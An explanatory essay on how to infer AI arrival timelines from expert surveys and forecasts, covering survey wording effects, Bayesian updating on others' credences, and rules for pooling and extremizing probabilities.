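# Inferring AI timelines from the distribution of expert opinion

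## What can be inferred from expert disagreement

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when artificial intelligence reaches a stated level of capability. Governments, companies and individuals need one to decide how soon to prepare. Most cannot work it out from the technical evidence, so they turn to experts, who disagree by decades.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that leaders of the top AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. The median expert on that panel gave 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100,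 according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). These milestones differ somewhat, but that doesn't explain the whole range of forecasts. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that researchers in the 2023 survey gave answers from the next few years to hundreds of years away when asked about a single milestone.

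In an older essay, *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky points out that no academic field studies when transformative AI will arrive, and that no job or credential makes a person an expert on it. The opinions of people who know something about AI are still evidence, because how near the technology is should have some effect on what they believe. It is hard to work out how large that effect is.

### Three uses of expert opinion

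Adopting one expert's view is quick, and it is reasonable when that expert plainly knows more than everyone else. On AI timelines, though, another expert with equal credentials will usually defend a date twenty years earlier or later, and a reader can easily choose the expert whose date they already liked.

Averaging all the views avoids that choice. It takes little effort and gives a fair summary of what a group believes, but it has faults as a way of revising one's own beliefs. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) sets these out. One is that the same opinions can give different results depending on the order in which a person learns them. Suppose three people assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 to a claim. If the first person meets the second and then the third, and averages each time, she ends at 0.6. If she meets them in the opposite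 order, she ends at 0.525, and if she meets both at once, she ends at 0.533.

The remaining use of expert opinions is to treat them as an observation. For each possible arrival date, the reader asks how likely experts would be to hold their current opinions if that date were the true one. This can give a very different answer from averaging the forecasts. If experts in some field always predicted a breakthrough in about twenty years, whether it was near or far, their average forecast would be twenty years. But a reader who knew of this habit would learn nothing from the forecast and should keep their earlier estimate, because the experts would have given the same answer whatever the true date.

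*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists three weaknesses of expert surveys: framing effects, selection bias and anchoring (the influence of a number the respondent has just seen). Averaging the answers leaves these distortions in. A reader who instead estimates how probable the recorded answers are can account for them, at least roughly.

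### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare two hypotheses, so a probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are those a person holds before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are those they hold afterwards. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio is one hypothesis's likelihood divided by the other's, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Easwaran and colleagues apply the rule to opinions by treating the fact that a colleague holds a certain probability as the evidence.

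### Example: two doctors disagree about a diagnosis

A patient has abdominal pain and estimates a 20% chance of appendicitis from the symptoms alone. A surgeon and a general practitioner examine the patient separately and reach opposite conclusions. The patient knows how often each doctor diagnoses appendicitis in people who have it and in people who do not. The numbers in this example are invented.

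| Doctor | Diagnoses appendicitis when it is present | Diagnoses appendicitis when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 90% | 60% |
| General practitioner | 60% | 10% |

Suppose the surgeon diagnoses appendicitis and the general practitioner rules it out. If the patient has appendicitis, the probability of this pair of opinions is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If the patient does not, it is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The likelihood ratio is 0.36 ÷ 0.54, or two thirds. The odds fall from 1:4 to 1:6, so the probability of appendicitis falls from 20% to about 14%.

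If instead the surgeon rules it out and the general practitioner diagnoses it, the likelihoods are 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The ratio is 1.5, so the probability rises to about 27%.

The doctors split one to one in both cases, so counting votes would treat them alike. The cases differ because the surgeon diagnoses appendicitis so readily that the diagnosis carries little information, whereas the general practitioner rarely does so without cause. Multiplying the two doctors' figures is valid only if their errors are unrelated. If the general practitioner had read the surgeon's notes first, the patient would need different numbers.

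### Agreement, and what it is worth

A posterior probability can be higher or lower than every opinion it takes into account, whereas an average always lies between the lowest and the highest. Easwaran and colleagues show this with a case from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% confident that a dosage is right, and an equally qualified colleague independently arrives at 96%. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, even though her colleague agrees with her. Christensen holds that she should become more confident. This holds as long as she thinks her colleague is more likely to report 96% if the dosage is right than if it is wrong.

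Easwaran and colleagues propose a shortcut that behaves this way, called Upco, for "updating on the credences of others" (a credence is the probability a person gives to a claim). Each person multiplies their own odds by the other's, which gives about 99.9% for the dosage. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), a later paper on the same rule, finds that laypeople can sometimes use it to resolve disagreements between experts.

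The rule is hard to apply to AI timelines because its simplest form suits people whose evidence is completely independent, and AI experts read many of the same papers and try the same products. If ten experts each gave a claim 60%, a reader who began at even odds and multiplied all their odds together would end above 98%. If all ten had relied on one article, an estimate near 60% would be far more sensible.

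A reader who applies Bayes' rule in full can avoid this trap by building the overlap into the likelihoods, but this requires prior beliefs about the experts' opinions, which most people don't have. Someone who has just met a professor, for example, has no prior beliefs about what the professor thinks. The number of cases also grows very fast. Easwaran and colleagues count more than 300,000 basic possibilities for a person considering only two claims, with two colleagues whose probabilities come in tenths. A reader of AI forecasts therefore has to simplify by grouping the arrival dates into a few hypotheses and describing the experts' opinions by a few broad features.

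### The milestone and the three hypotheses

The running example below is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone behind the 2047 figure. Grace and colleagues define it as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore aspects of tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. By this definition, HLMI could arrive while most people still have their jobs.

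Three hypotheses divide up the possible dates. The priors are invented.

| Hypothesis | When HLMI arrives | Invented prior |
|---|---|---|
| Early | By the end of 2031 | 20% |
| Middle | 2032–2046 | 35% |
| Late | After 2046, or never | 45% |

These priors represent the beliefs of a reader who has considered other evidence, such as the past pace of AI progress and the history of other technologies, but not yet expert opinion. This condition is hard to meet in practice because anyone who follows the news has already picked up some expert opinion. A reader whose prior includes that opinion will count it twice.

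With three hypotheses, the odds form of the rule applies to each pair. The prior odds of the early hypothesis to the late one are 20 to 45, or 4 to 9. If a pattern of opinion were twice as probable under the early hypothesis as under the late one, the odds would become 8 to 9. To get probabilities for all three hypotheses, the reader multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides each product by the sum of the three products.

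The division is coarse because the late hypothesis includes arrival in 2050, arrival in 2150 and no arrival at all, and experts might well hold different opinions today in those three cases. A finer division would need more likelihoods, and a reader would have to guess most of them.

### One expert's uncertainty and the spread between experts

A combined forecast can be wide because each expert is unsure or because the experts are fairly sure of different things. For example, two hypothetical panels of ten people could both give an average chance of 50% that HLMI arrives before 2047, even if everyone on the first panel gives 50%, while five people on the second give 95% and five give 5%.

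The panels call for different inferences. Members of the undecided panel are in effect reporting that they have found little evidence either way. Something has persuaded each half of the divided panel, and whatever happens, five people will have given the outcome only a 5% chance. The average of 50% does not help a reader judge which of the three hypotheses would make two such confident camps most likely to form.

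A survey has to collect more than one date from each person to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers, and averaged the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) treats fitting and aggregation as separate steps and notes that each involves judgement.

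Murphy and colleagues measured both kinds of uncertainty on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose 339 experts answer monthly questions. Across all the questions that let panellists express uncertainty, individual forecasters' own doubt accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement between forecasters for 51%. Those questions covered matters such as electricity use and working hours, so the split may be different for the date of HLMI. Still, the result suggests that a reader who looks only at the experts' central dates will miss about half of the uncertainty.

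A narrow band on a chart of survey results doesn't necessarily mean that experts agree. Grace and colleagues explain that the band around the combined forecast was narrower in the 2023 survey than the year before because more people had answered, not because their predictions had converged. Experts also may not know how much they disagree. When the same survey asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), only 10% answered "a lot".

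### Who the experts are

Reports on AI timelines use the word "experts" for at least four groups of people, who are in a position to know different things.

Published AI researchers understand the technology and have watched it develop. But Grace and colleagues, who surveyed them, caution that these researchers are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect progress. 80,000 Hours adds that a specialist in one type of algorithm can publish papers without being good at judging trends across the field.

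Staff at AI laboratories can see systems before the public does. 80,000 Hours judges that the leaders of these laboratories have the best view of the next generation, but the industry selects them for optimism, and they need to raise money. People who build AI have part of the relevant information, but forecasting is a different activity from building. Karnofsky compares asking them for a date with asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change.

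Professional forecasters are practiced at estimating the probability of uncertain events. The best known are the superforecasters, most of whom earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They have mostly shown their skill on near-term political and economic questions, and it may not extend to an unprecedented event decades away. Many also know less about AI than AI researchers do. Their forecasts can differ widely. According to 80,000 Hours, one group of superforecasters in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s, while Samotsvety, a team with more interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030 on the same definition a year later. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts may explain some of the gap.

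Many AI safety researchers, who study how advanced systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, have spent more time on the timeline question than the other groups and draw on a wider range of material. The reports that Karnofsky relies on, many of them from the grant-making organisation he then helped to lead, cover neuroscience, the cost of computing, economic growth and the history of AI hype. He concedes that the discussion around these reports was small, homogeneous and insular. Someone who expects HLMI in 2150 also has less reason to take up AI safety research.

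The groups overlap, so a careless count could include the same person twice. For example, one of Samotsvety's leaders also worked on AI 2027, a forecasting project that put roughly a 25% chance on "superhuman coders" arriving in 2027.

A person's profession may be a poor guide to their forecast. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on the LEAP panel. The panel as a whole, however, disagreed widely. In 2025, a quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave a chance below 30%.

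## Recording what experts believe

Most opinions about AI timelines reach the public as a year in a headline or a remark in an interview. To judge how probable those opinions are under each hypothesis, a reader needs to know which milestone each person had in mind, when they answered and in what form. Most of the opinions recorded in close to this much detail come from a few surveys and one forecasting website.

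### The main sources

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, in addition to the 1,580 in its title. Almost all the questions in the 2023 survey had also appeared in the previous two, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

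The fourth and latest wave came out in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 2,052 (10%) replied. After they removed people they had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 wave. It also gave a 50% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2098. FAOL is the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

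These are the newest figures in the series, but they predate the AI systems released in 2025 and 2026. The sample probably also underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find respondents.

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, has more recent answers. In the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree, at some time before 2100, that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it does. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

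The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement. Assuming it comes before 2100, the experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. Multiplying the probabilities by 0.8 to include that chance gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On these numbers, a typical expert's probability doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

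Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join. On its questions about general AI, participants enter a probability distribution over dates, which they can change at any time, and the site combines these into a running community forecast. Each question specifies the criteria for deciding whether the milestone has been reached. These criteria differ from the definitions in the surveys, so a Metaculus forecast is not a forecast of when HLMI will arrive. Participants can see the community forecast while making their own, which makes it hard to tell how many independent judgements the community forecast contains.

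The last source is a small survey of people who lead work on AI safety and other catastrophic risks. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, whether or not employers chose to use it. The median attendee gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Of these attendees, 48 also gave a year for a 25% chance, with a median of 2030 and a latest answer of 2040.

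| Survey | People who answered | When they answered | Milestone | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, third wave | 2,778 published authors | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| | | | FAOL | 2116 |
| AI researchers, fourth wave | 1,580 published authors | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| | | | FAOL | 2098 |
| LEAP, eighth wave | Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
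| Summit attendees | 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields | February 2026 | AI could automate over 90% of roles | 2033 |

LEAP's date is later than both HLMI dates, even though its tests of ability and cost are easier to meet. A machine that met the HLMI definition would also pass those tests, because they leave out physical work and allow the machine to be more expensive than a person. LEAP also requires the system to be on sale and the panel to recognise it, which might add a few years. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from who answered and how the organisers asked the question.

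The summit survey's milestone concerns occupations and includes manual work, so it resembles FAOL more than HLMI. Several attendees commented that they would have given earlier dates for work done on a computer, and one put the difference at one to three years. Even so, the attendees' median is 65 years earlier than the researchers' latest date for FAOL. The summit question leaves out the hardest tenth of roles, so someone who expects a few occupations to remain unautomated for a very long time could consistently give both dates. But the attendees also differ a great deal from a typical conference author, and comparing the two medians cannot show how much of the gap comes from the question and how much from the people.

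### Spread between people and within one forecast

LEAP and the summit organisers both published quartiles, but of different things. In LEAP, the experts' typical forecast reaches 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, so these years show the uncertainty within a forecast. The summit's quartiles, 2031 and 2036, enclose the middle half of the attendees' 50% dates. They show how much the attendees disagreed, but not how sure each attendee was.

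The researcher surveys let us compare the two for HLMI itself. Adamczewski gives the 2023 answers before any curve-fitting. The table below covers respondents who said how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely.

| Chance of HLMI | 15th percentile of answers | Median answer | 85th percentile of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 7 years | 20 years | 50 years |
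| 90% | 15 years | 50 years | 100 years |

The 50% row shows how much respondents disagree, with the middle 70% putting their even-odds date between 7 and 50 years away. The median column gives an idea of one typical person's uncertainty, with a 10% chance within 5 years and a 90% chance within 50. The two ranges are almost equally wide, at 43 and 45 years, though the comparison is approximate because the first covers 70% of the people and the second covers 80% of a person's probability. Their similarity is consistent with what Murphy and colleagues found on LEAP's other questions, where uncertainty and disagreement contributed about equally to the total variation.

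The corners of the table are also worth recording, because the tails can be evidence for or against a hypothesis when the median isn't. At least 15% of these respondents thought HLMI would take a century or more to become 90% likely, and at least 15% thought it would be 90% likely within 15 years, by 2038.

Members of a group can agree closely on a central date while each remains very unsure. The 59 summit attendees' 50% dates all fall within 18 years of each other. In January 2026, by contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, gave artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human experts) a 10% chance by 2027 and a 90% chance only by 2195. His colleague Eli Lifland's 10% and 90% dates were 2028 and 2165. These ranges are wide partly because superintelligence is a harder milestone than the summit's, but both men are known for short timelines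 and still thought it could take more than a century.

### Tasks and occupations

The largest known effect of wording in these surveys is the gap between HLMI and FAOL. In 2023 the 50% dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, 69 years apart, and the 10% dates were 2027 and 2037. In the fourth wave the 50% dates were still 56 years apart.

The gap is strange because the two milestones are nearly the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines meet the HLMI definition, it is hard to see which occupation they could not perform. FAOL should therefore arrive at most slightly later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 people the HLMI question and 774 the FAOL question. They assigned the questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from a real difference of opinion between the two groups, and most of it must come from the questions themselves.

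Grace and colleagues say they do not know how to explain the 69-year gap, but they list several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Without that instruction, people who expect a war or some other catastrophe to interrupt research would give later dates. But this could explain such a large gap only if a great many respondents thought a disruption likely.

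The order of the questions may have had more influence. Before they reached FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could take over from truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just thought of the hardest case may well give a later date than someone who answers a question about "every task" without thinking of any particular one. If this is the cause, respondents considered their FAOL answers more carefully, though they may also have given too much weight to a single vivid example.

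Respondents may also have read the questions differently. They might have taken automation of an occupation to include physical work, or to mean that employers have adopted the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. The occupations they named as the last to be automated are some evidence against the physical-work explanation. The largest category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56, and most people with those jobs in mind were not thinking mainly of manual skill.

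Some of the survey's questions are less sensitive to wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, four versions of a question about outcomes as bad as human extinction got similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5% for most and 10% for one. Those versions probably differed less from each other than the "tasks" and "occupations" questions did. But the similar answers suggest that respondents weren't just picking numbers at random, and that something about predicting when full automation will happen makes answers unusually sensitive to wording.

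If changing the question from tasks to occupations can move the combined forecast by more than half a century, a difference of five or ten years between two surveys with different wording is almost no evidence about whether the two groups disagree. The size of this gap also makes it misleading to quote only the HLMI date of 2047. Adamczewski found that people have reported the HLMI date far more widely than the FAOL date, although the survey gave both equal prominence.

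### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts asks about dates in two formats, and each respondent sees only one of them throughout the survey. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say how many years it will take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years format, they give the probability that the milestone arrives within each of three periods: 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, and 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL.

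Questions with fixed years produce later forecasts than questions with fixed probabilities, though a person with a settled distribution in mind would give equivalent answers to both. Among the 2023 respondents, the combined forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 34 years (roughly 2057) with fixed years and after 17 years (roughly 2040) with fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate and gave the two equal weight, so the published date of 2047 combines two quite different results.

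The same effect appears in the raw answers, without any curve-fitting. Respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%. For a narrower milestone, the automation of retail sales jobs, a forecast of 50% by 2043 was the median answer among respondents given fixed years, but it was at the 85th percentile, later than most forecasts, among those given fixed probabilities.

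One likely reason is that doubters can express their view more easily in the fixed-years format. A person who thinks FAOL will never happen, or not for many centuries, can write 0% for all three periods, and at least 15% of respondents gave 0% even for 50 years. The fixed-probabilities format has no equally natural way to say "never", because it assumes that the milestone will at some point become 90% likely. Some people entered enormous numbers instead, so the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

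This matters for the late hypothesis in the running example, which includes the possibility that HLMI never arrives. Fixed-probability answers poorly record how many experts take that possibility seriously. LEAP handles it better by first asking for the chance that the milestone arrives this century, and then for the year.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

No instrument measures whether AGI exists, so LEAP asks its experts to forecast the panel's future judgement of whether it does. This gives the question a definite answer that everyone can check later, but the resulting forecast combines a belief about AI with a belief about how other experts will react to it.

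In 2025 the institute misreported a result collected in this format. In one of the first waves, LEAP experts read descriptions of slower and faster AI progress by 2030 and estimated what share of the panel would choose each as the best match for reality. The average estimate for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. The institute's report at first presented this as a plain probability, and commentators repeated it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), for instance, wrote that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of rapid progress, in a passage that contrasted the panel with the far bolder leaders of AI companies.

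A share of votes and a probability are different quantities. Suppose every expert is certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. The average estimate of that share is then 23%. The average would also be 23% if every expert saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel would choose the rapid scenario, and a 77% chance that nobody would. But in the second case every expert gives a 23% chance that a majority will choose the rapid scenario, while in the first every expert rules that out.

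After criticism led in part by a writer using the name titotal, the institute corrected the text. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the new version, which says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change to the post. The correction didn't change the data, but it ruled out the most natural reading of them, that the experts gave rapid progress a 23% probability. A reader who had recorded that probability would have to remove it, and nothing in the answers shows what number should replace it.

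The AGI question of 2026 is safer because it concerns the chance of a definite event, a majority vote. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the 80% in those terms, though the heading above it shortens the result to "Most experts expect 'AGI' before 2100". A footnote defines AGI differently, requiring the system to beat the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. Anyone recording the result should keep the definition given with the question in the body of the page and note the discrepancy.

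A majority vote could also come years after AGI arrives, since experts may dispute whether an existing system qualifies. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is small and a media company gathered it, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Still, the poll found researchers divided over whether AGI already exists, with most believing that it does not.

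### Adamczewski's reanalysis

The analysts took several steps to get from the raw answers to the published date of 2047, and Adamczewski tested how much each step matters. His results show which features of the 2023 forecast come from the respondents and which come from the analysts.

The original analysis fitted a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three answers. Such a curve can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three, so it often misstates the answers people explicitly gave. The fitting procedure made this worse by treating an error of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere, even though an error that is small near 50% can turn slight doubt into near-certainty near 99%. One respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplied that person's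 odds several hundred times.

Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast barely changed. The gamma curves' poor fit distorts individual opinions, which matters when counting how many experts hold extreme views, but averaging removes most of the distortion.

The next step, combining the curves, makes a bigger difference. Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. A mean of everyone's dates would be useless, because a few people who answer in millions of years would push it far past everyone else's answers. Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies people's odds together and takes the appropriate root. This method responds strongly to extreme views. It combines forecasts of 10% and 1% into about 3.2%, and if the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the result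 falls to about 1.0%, while the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. But many respondents' curves sit at almost exactly 0% or 100% in a given year, and a single such answer pulls the combined result to 0% or 100%.

He settled on the median, which conveniently gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. He says he has very low confidence that it improves on the mean. The median also makes the group look more certain than the mean does, because it ignores how far away the dissenting half of the sample is.

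His other changes concern presentation. He merged the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast and drew the range of the middle half of respondents around it. The table compares his result with the original method.

| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
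| HLMI and FAOL merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His 50% date for FAOL differs slightly from the published 2116. In the running example, the HLMI row gives roughly 20% to the early hypothesis, 30% to the middle one and 50% to the late one. The FAOL row gives less than 20% to the early and middle hypotheses together. These percentages are the respondents' pooled beliefs about the date, so a reader cannot use them as likelihoods in Bayes' rule.

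Merging the two questions makes sense if HLMI and FAOL are the same event. If respondents understood them as different events, the merged date of 2073 is not a forecast of either one. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in merging them. For a reader whose hypotheses concern HLMI, it seems better to keep the HLMI answers separate and use the FAOL answers to gauge how unstable the HLMI answers are.

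He is most confident about the value of showing the range of responses, which a single curve can't convey. On the merged question, a quarter of experts gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, while another quarter gave more than 60%. By 2103, the middle half of answers ranged from 25% to 100%.

The answers are also distributed differently for the two milestones. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, they form two large clusters, near 0% and near 100%, with relatively few people in between. For HLMI, the answers are skewed, but Adamczewski found no division this strong in any year.

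### A checklist for recording an opinion

Surveys report most of the following details in their methods sections. In interviews, essays and social media posts, a reader has to look for them, and should write "unknown" for any the person doesn't give.

1. Milestone. Copy the definition in full, since a label such as "AGI" can stand for very different things. Note whether it includes physical work, whether it covers all tasks or only most, whether it sets a limit on cost, and whether it requires adoption or only feasibility.
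2. Date asked. Use the day on which the person answered, which may be almost two years before publication. Turn answers such as "in twenty years" into calendar years from that day.
3. Format. Record whether the person gave a year for a stated probability, a probability for a stated year, a forecast of other people's votes or an unprompted remark. Keep every point they gave, including the 10% and 90% points, and note any questions that came just before.
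4. Conditions. Write down assumptions such as "if science continues without disruption" or "if it happens before 2100", along with the person's probability that the condition holds, if they gave one.
5. Independent impression. This is what a person would believe on their own evidence, before deferring to anyone. Note whether the answer is of this kind or whether the person has moved towards a colleague, a survey or a community forecast. Few surveys ask, so the best clue is often the reasons that people offer.

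A public remark can leave out much of what a reader needs to interpret a forecast. In an invented example, the founder of a software company tells an interviewer in March 2026 that "we get AGI around 2030". She doesn't define AGI. The date of her forecast is clear, but she gives a single year without a probability, and 2030 could be her median, her most likely year or the earliest year that wouldn't surprise her. She states no conditions, although she may be assuming that investment will continue. When the interviewer asks why she chose 2030, she replies that most of the people she trusts have settled on about that year, so the record should mark her view as at least partly deferred. She could easily have made the same remark under any of the three hypotheses, so a reader should assign it a similar likelihood under each.

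## Combining forecasts and discounting shared sources

Most reports of expert opinion reduce many forecasts to one number. Statisticians call this pooling when it follows a fixed rule. The pooled number depends on the rule, and how much to trust that number depends on how much of their evidence the experts share, which the forecasts don't show.

### Three pooling rules

Suppose three experts give probabilities of 10%, 30% and 80% that HLMI will arrive by the end of 2046, a period that covers both the early and middle hypotheses.

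The median is the middle forecast when the forecasts are sorted by size, so here it is 30%. With an even number of forecasts, it is halfway between the middle two.

The linear pool is the ordinary average:

pooled probability = (p1 + p2 + … + pn) ÷ n

This gives 40%. A reader who trusts some experts more than others can use a weighted average instead.

The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. Each probability p becomes odds of p ÷ (1 − p), and then:

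pooled odds = (o1 × o2 × … × on)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds ÷ (1 + pooled odds)

The three experts' odds are 0.111, 0.429 and 4. Their product is 0.190, and the cube root of that is 0.575, which corresponds to a pooled probability of about 37%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so many writers call this method averaging the log odds.

For these forecasts the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds nearly agree. They separate when one expert becomes very confident.

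| Third expert's forecast | Median | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 40% | 37% |
| 99% | 30% | 46% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 30% | 47% | 78% |

Raising one expert's forecast from 99% to 99.9% hardly affects the linear pool, but it multiplies that expert's odds by ten and raises the geometric mean by 15 points. That increase is justified if the expert really has ten times stronger evidence, but not if they just typed an extra digit.

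### When each rule makes sense

Researchers have proposed many other rules, which Genest and Zidek (1986) classify in *Combining Probability Distributions*. For AI timelines, the choice among the three rules above depends mainly on why the reader thinks the experts disagree.

The median suits a large sample in which some people may have misread the question or answered carelessly, and Adamczewski chose it for the researcher survey. It works poorly for three people because it ignores almost all the information in the highest and lowest forecasts.

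The linear pool is exactly right if one expert has the correct probability and the reader has no idea which one. A forum post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, describes this case with two experts.

The choice of rule can matter a great deal when a mistake could do serious harm. If one engineer gives a dam a 50% chance of failing this year and another gives it one in a billion, the linear pool is 25%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 0.003%. People who live below the dam and can't tell which engineer has made an error should go by the 25%.

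The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend when all the experts are competent and have seen different parts of the evidence. It is also consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose a new result is twice as likely if HLMI arrives by 2046 as if it doesn't, and all three experts double their odds. The geometric mean of odds doubles too, to 1.15, or about 54%. The linear pool is not consistent in this way, since averaging the experts' revised forecasts gives 51%, but applying the same result directly to the old average of 40% gives 57%.

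The linear pool handles groups of dates more consistently than the geometric mean does. Suppose one expert gives 10%, 80% and 10% to the early, middle and late hypotheses, and another gives 50%, 10% and 40%. The linear pool gives the early hypothesis 30% however the reader groups the other dates. If the reader takes geometric means across all three hypotheses and scales them to add up to 100%, the early hypothesis gets 32%. If the reader first merges middle and late into one "not early" hypothesis, the early hypothesis gets 25%, even though the experts' beliefs are the same.

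A reader could use the linear pool when the experts hold incompatible theories of how AI will develop, since at most one of those theories is right. The geometric mean of odds is reasonable when the experts broadly share a theory and differ over details. If the two rules give very different answers, a few extreme forecasts are probably the cause, and it's worth checking the reasons behind them before choosing a rule.

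### Extremizing

Pooled forecasts are often too cautious. If five experts each give a claim a 60% probability for different reasons, all three rules return 60%, but someone who knew all five reasons could be much more confident.

Extremizing means pushing a pooled probability towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use this formula:

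extremized probability = p^a ÷ (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

Here p is the pooled probability and a sets how far the formula moves p away from 50%. The formula is equivalent to raising the pooled odds to the power a, so p doesn't change when a is 1. When a is 2.5, the value they use as an example, 60% becomes 73%, 40% becomes 27% and 50% stays the same.

Baron and colleagues found that moving averaged probabilities further from 50% improved forecasts of international events. This works partly because probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%. If the best possible estimate is 99%, a forecaster can err upwards by at most one point but downwards by fifty. The errors don't cancel, so the mean ends up below 99%.

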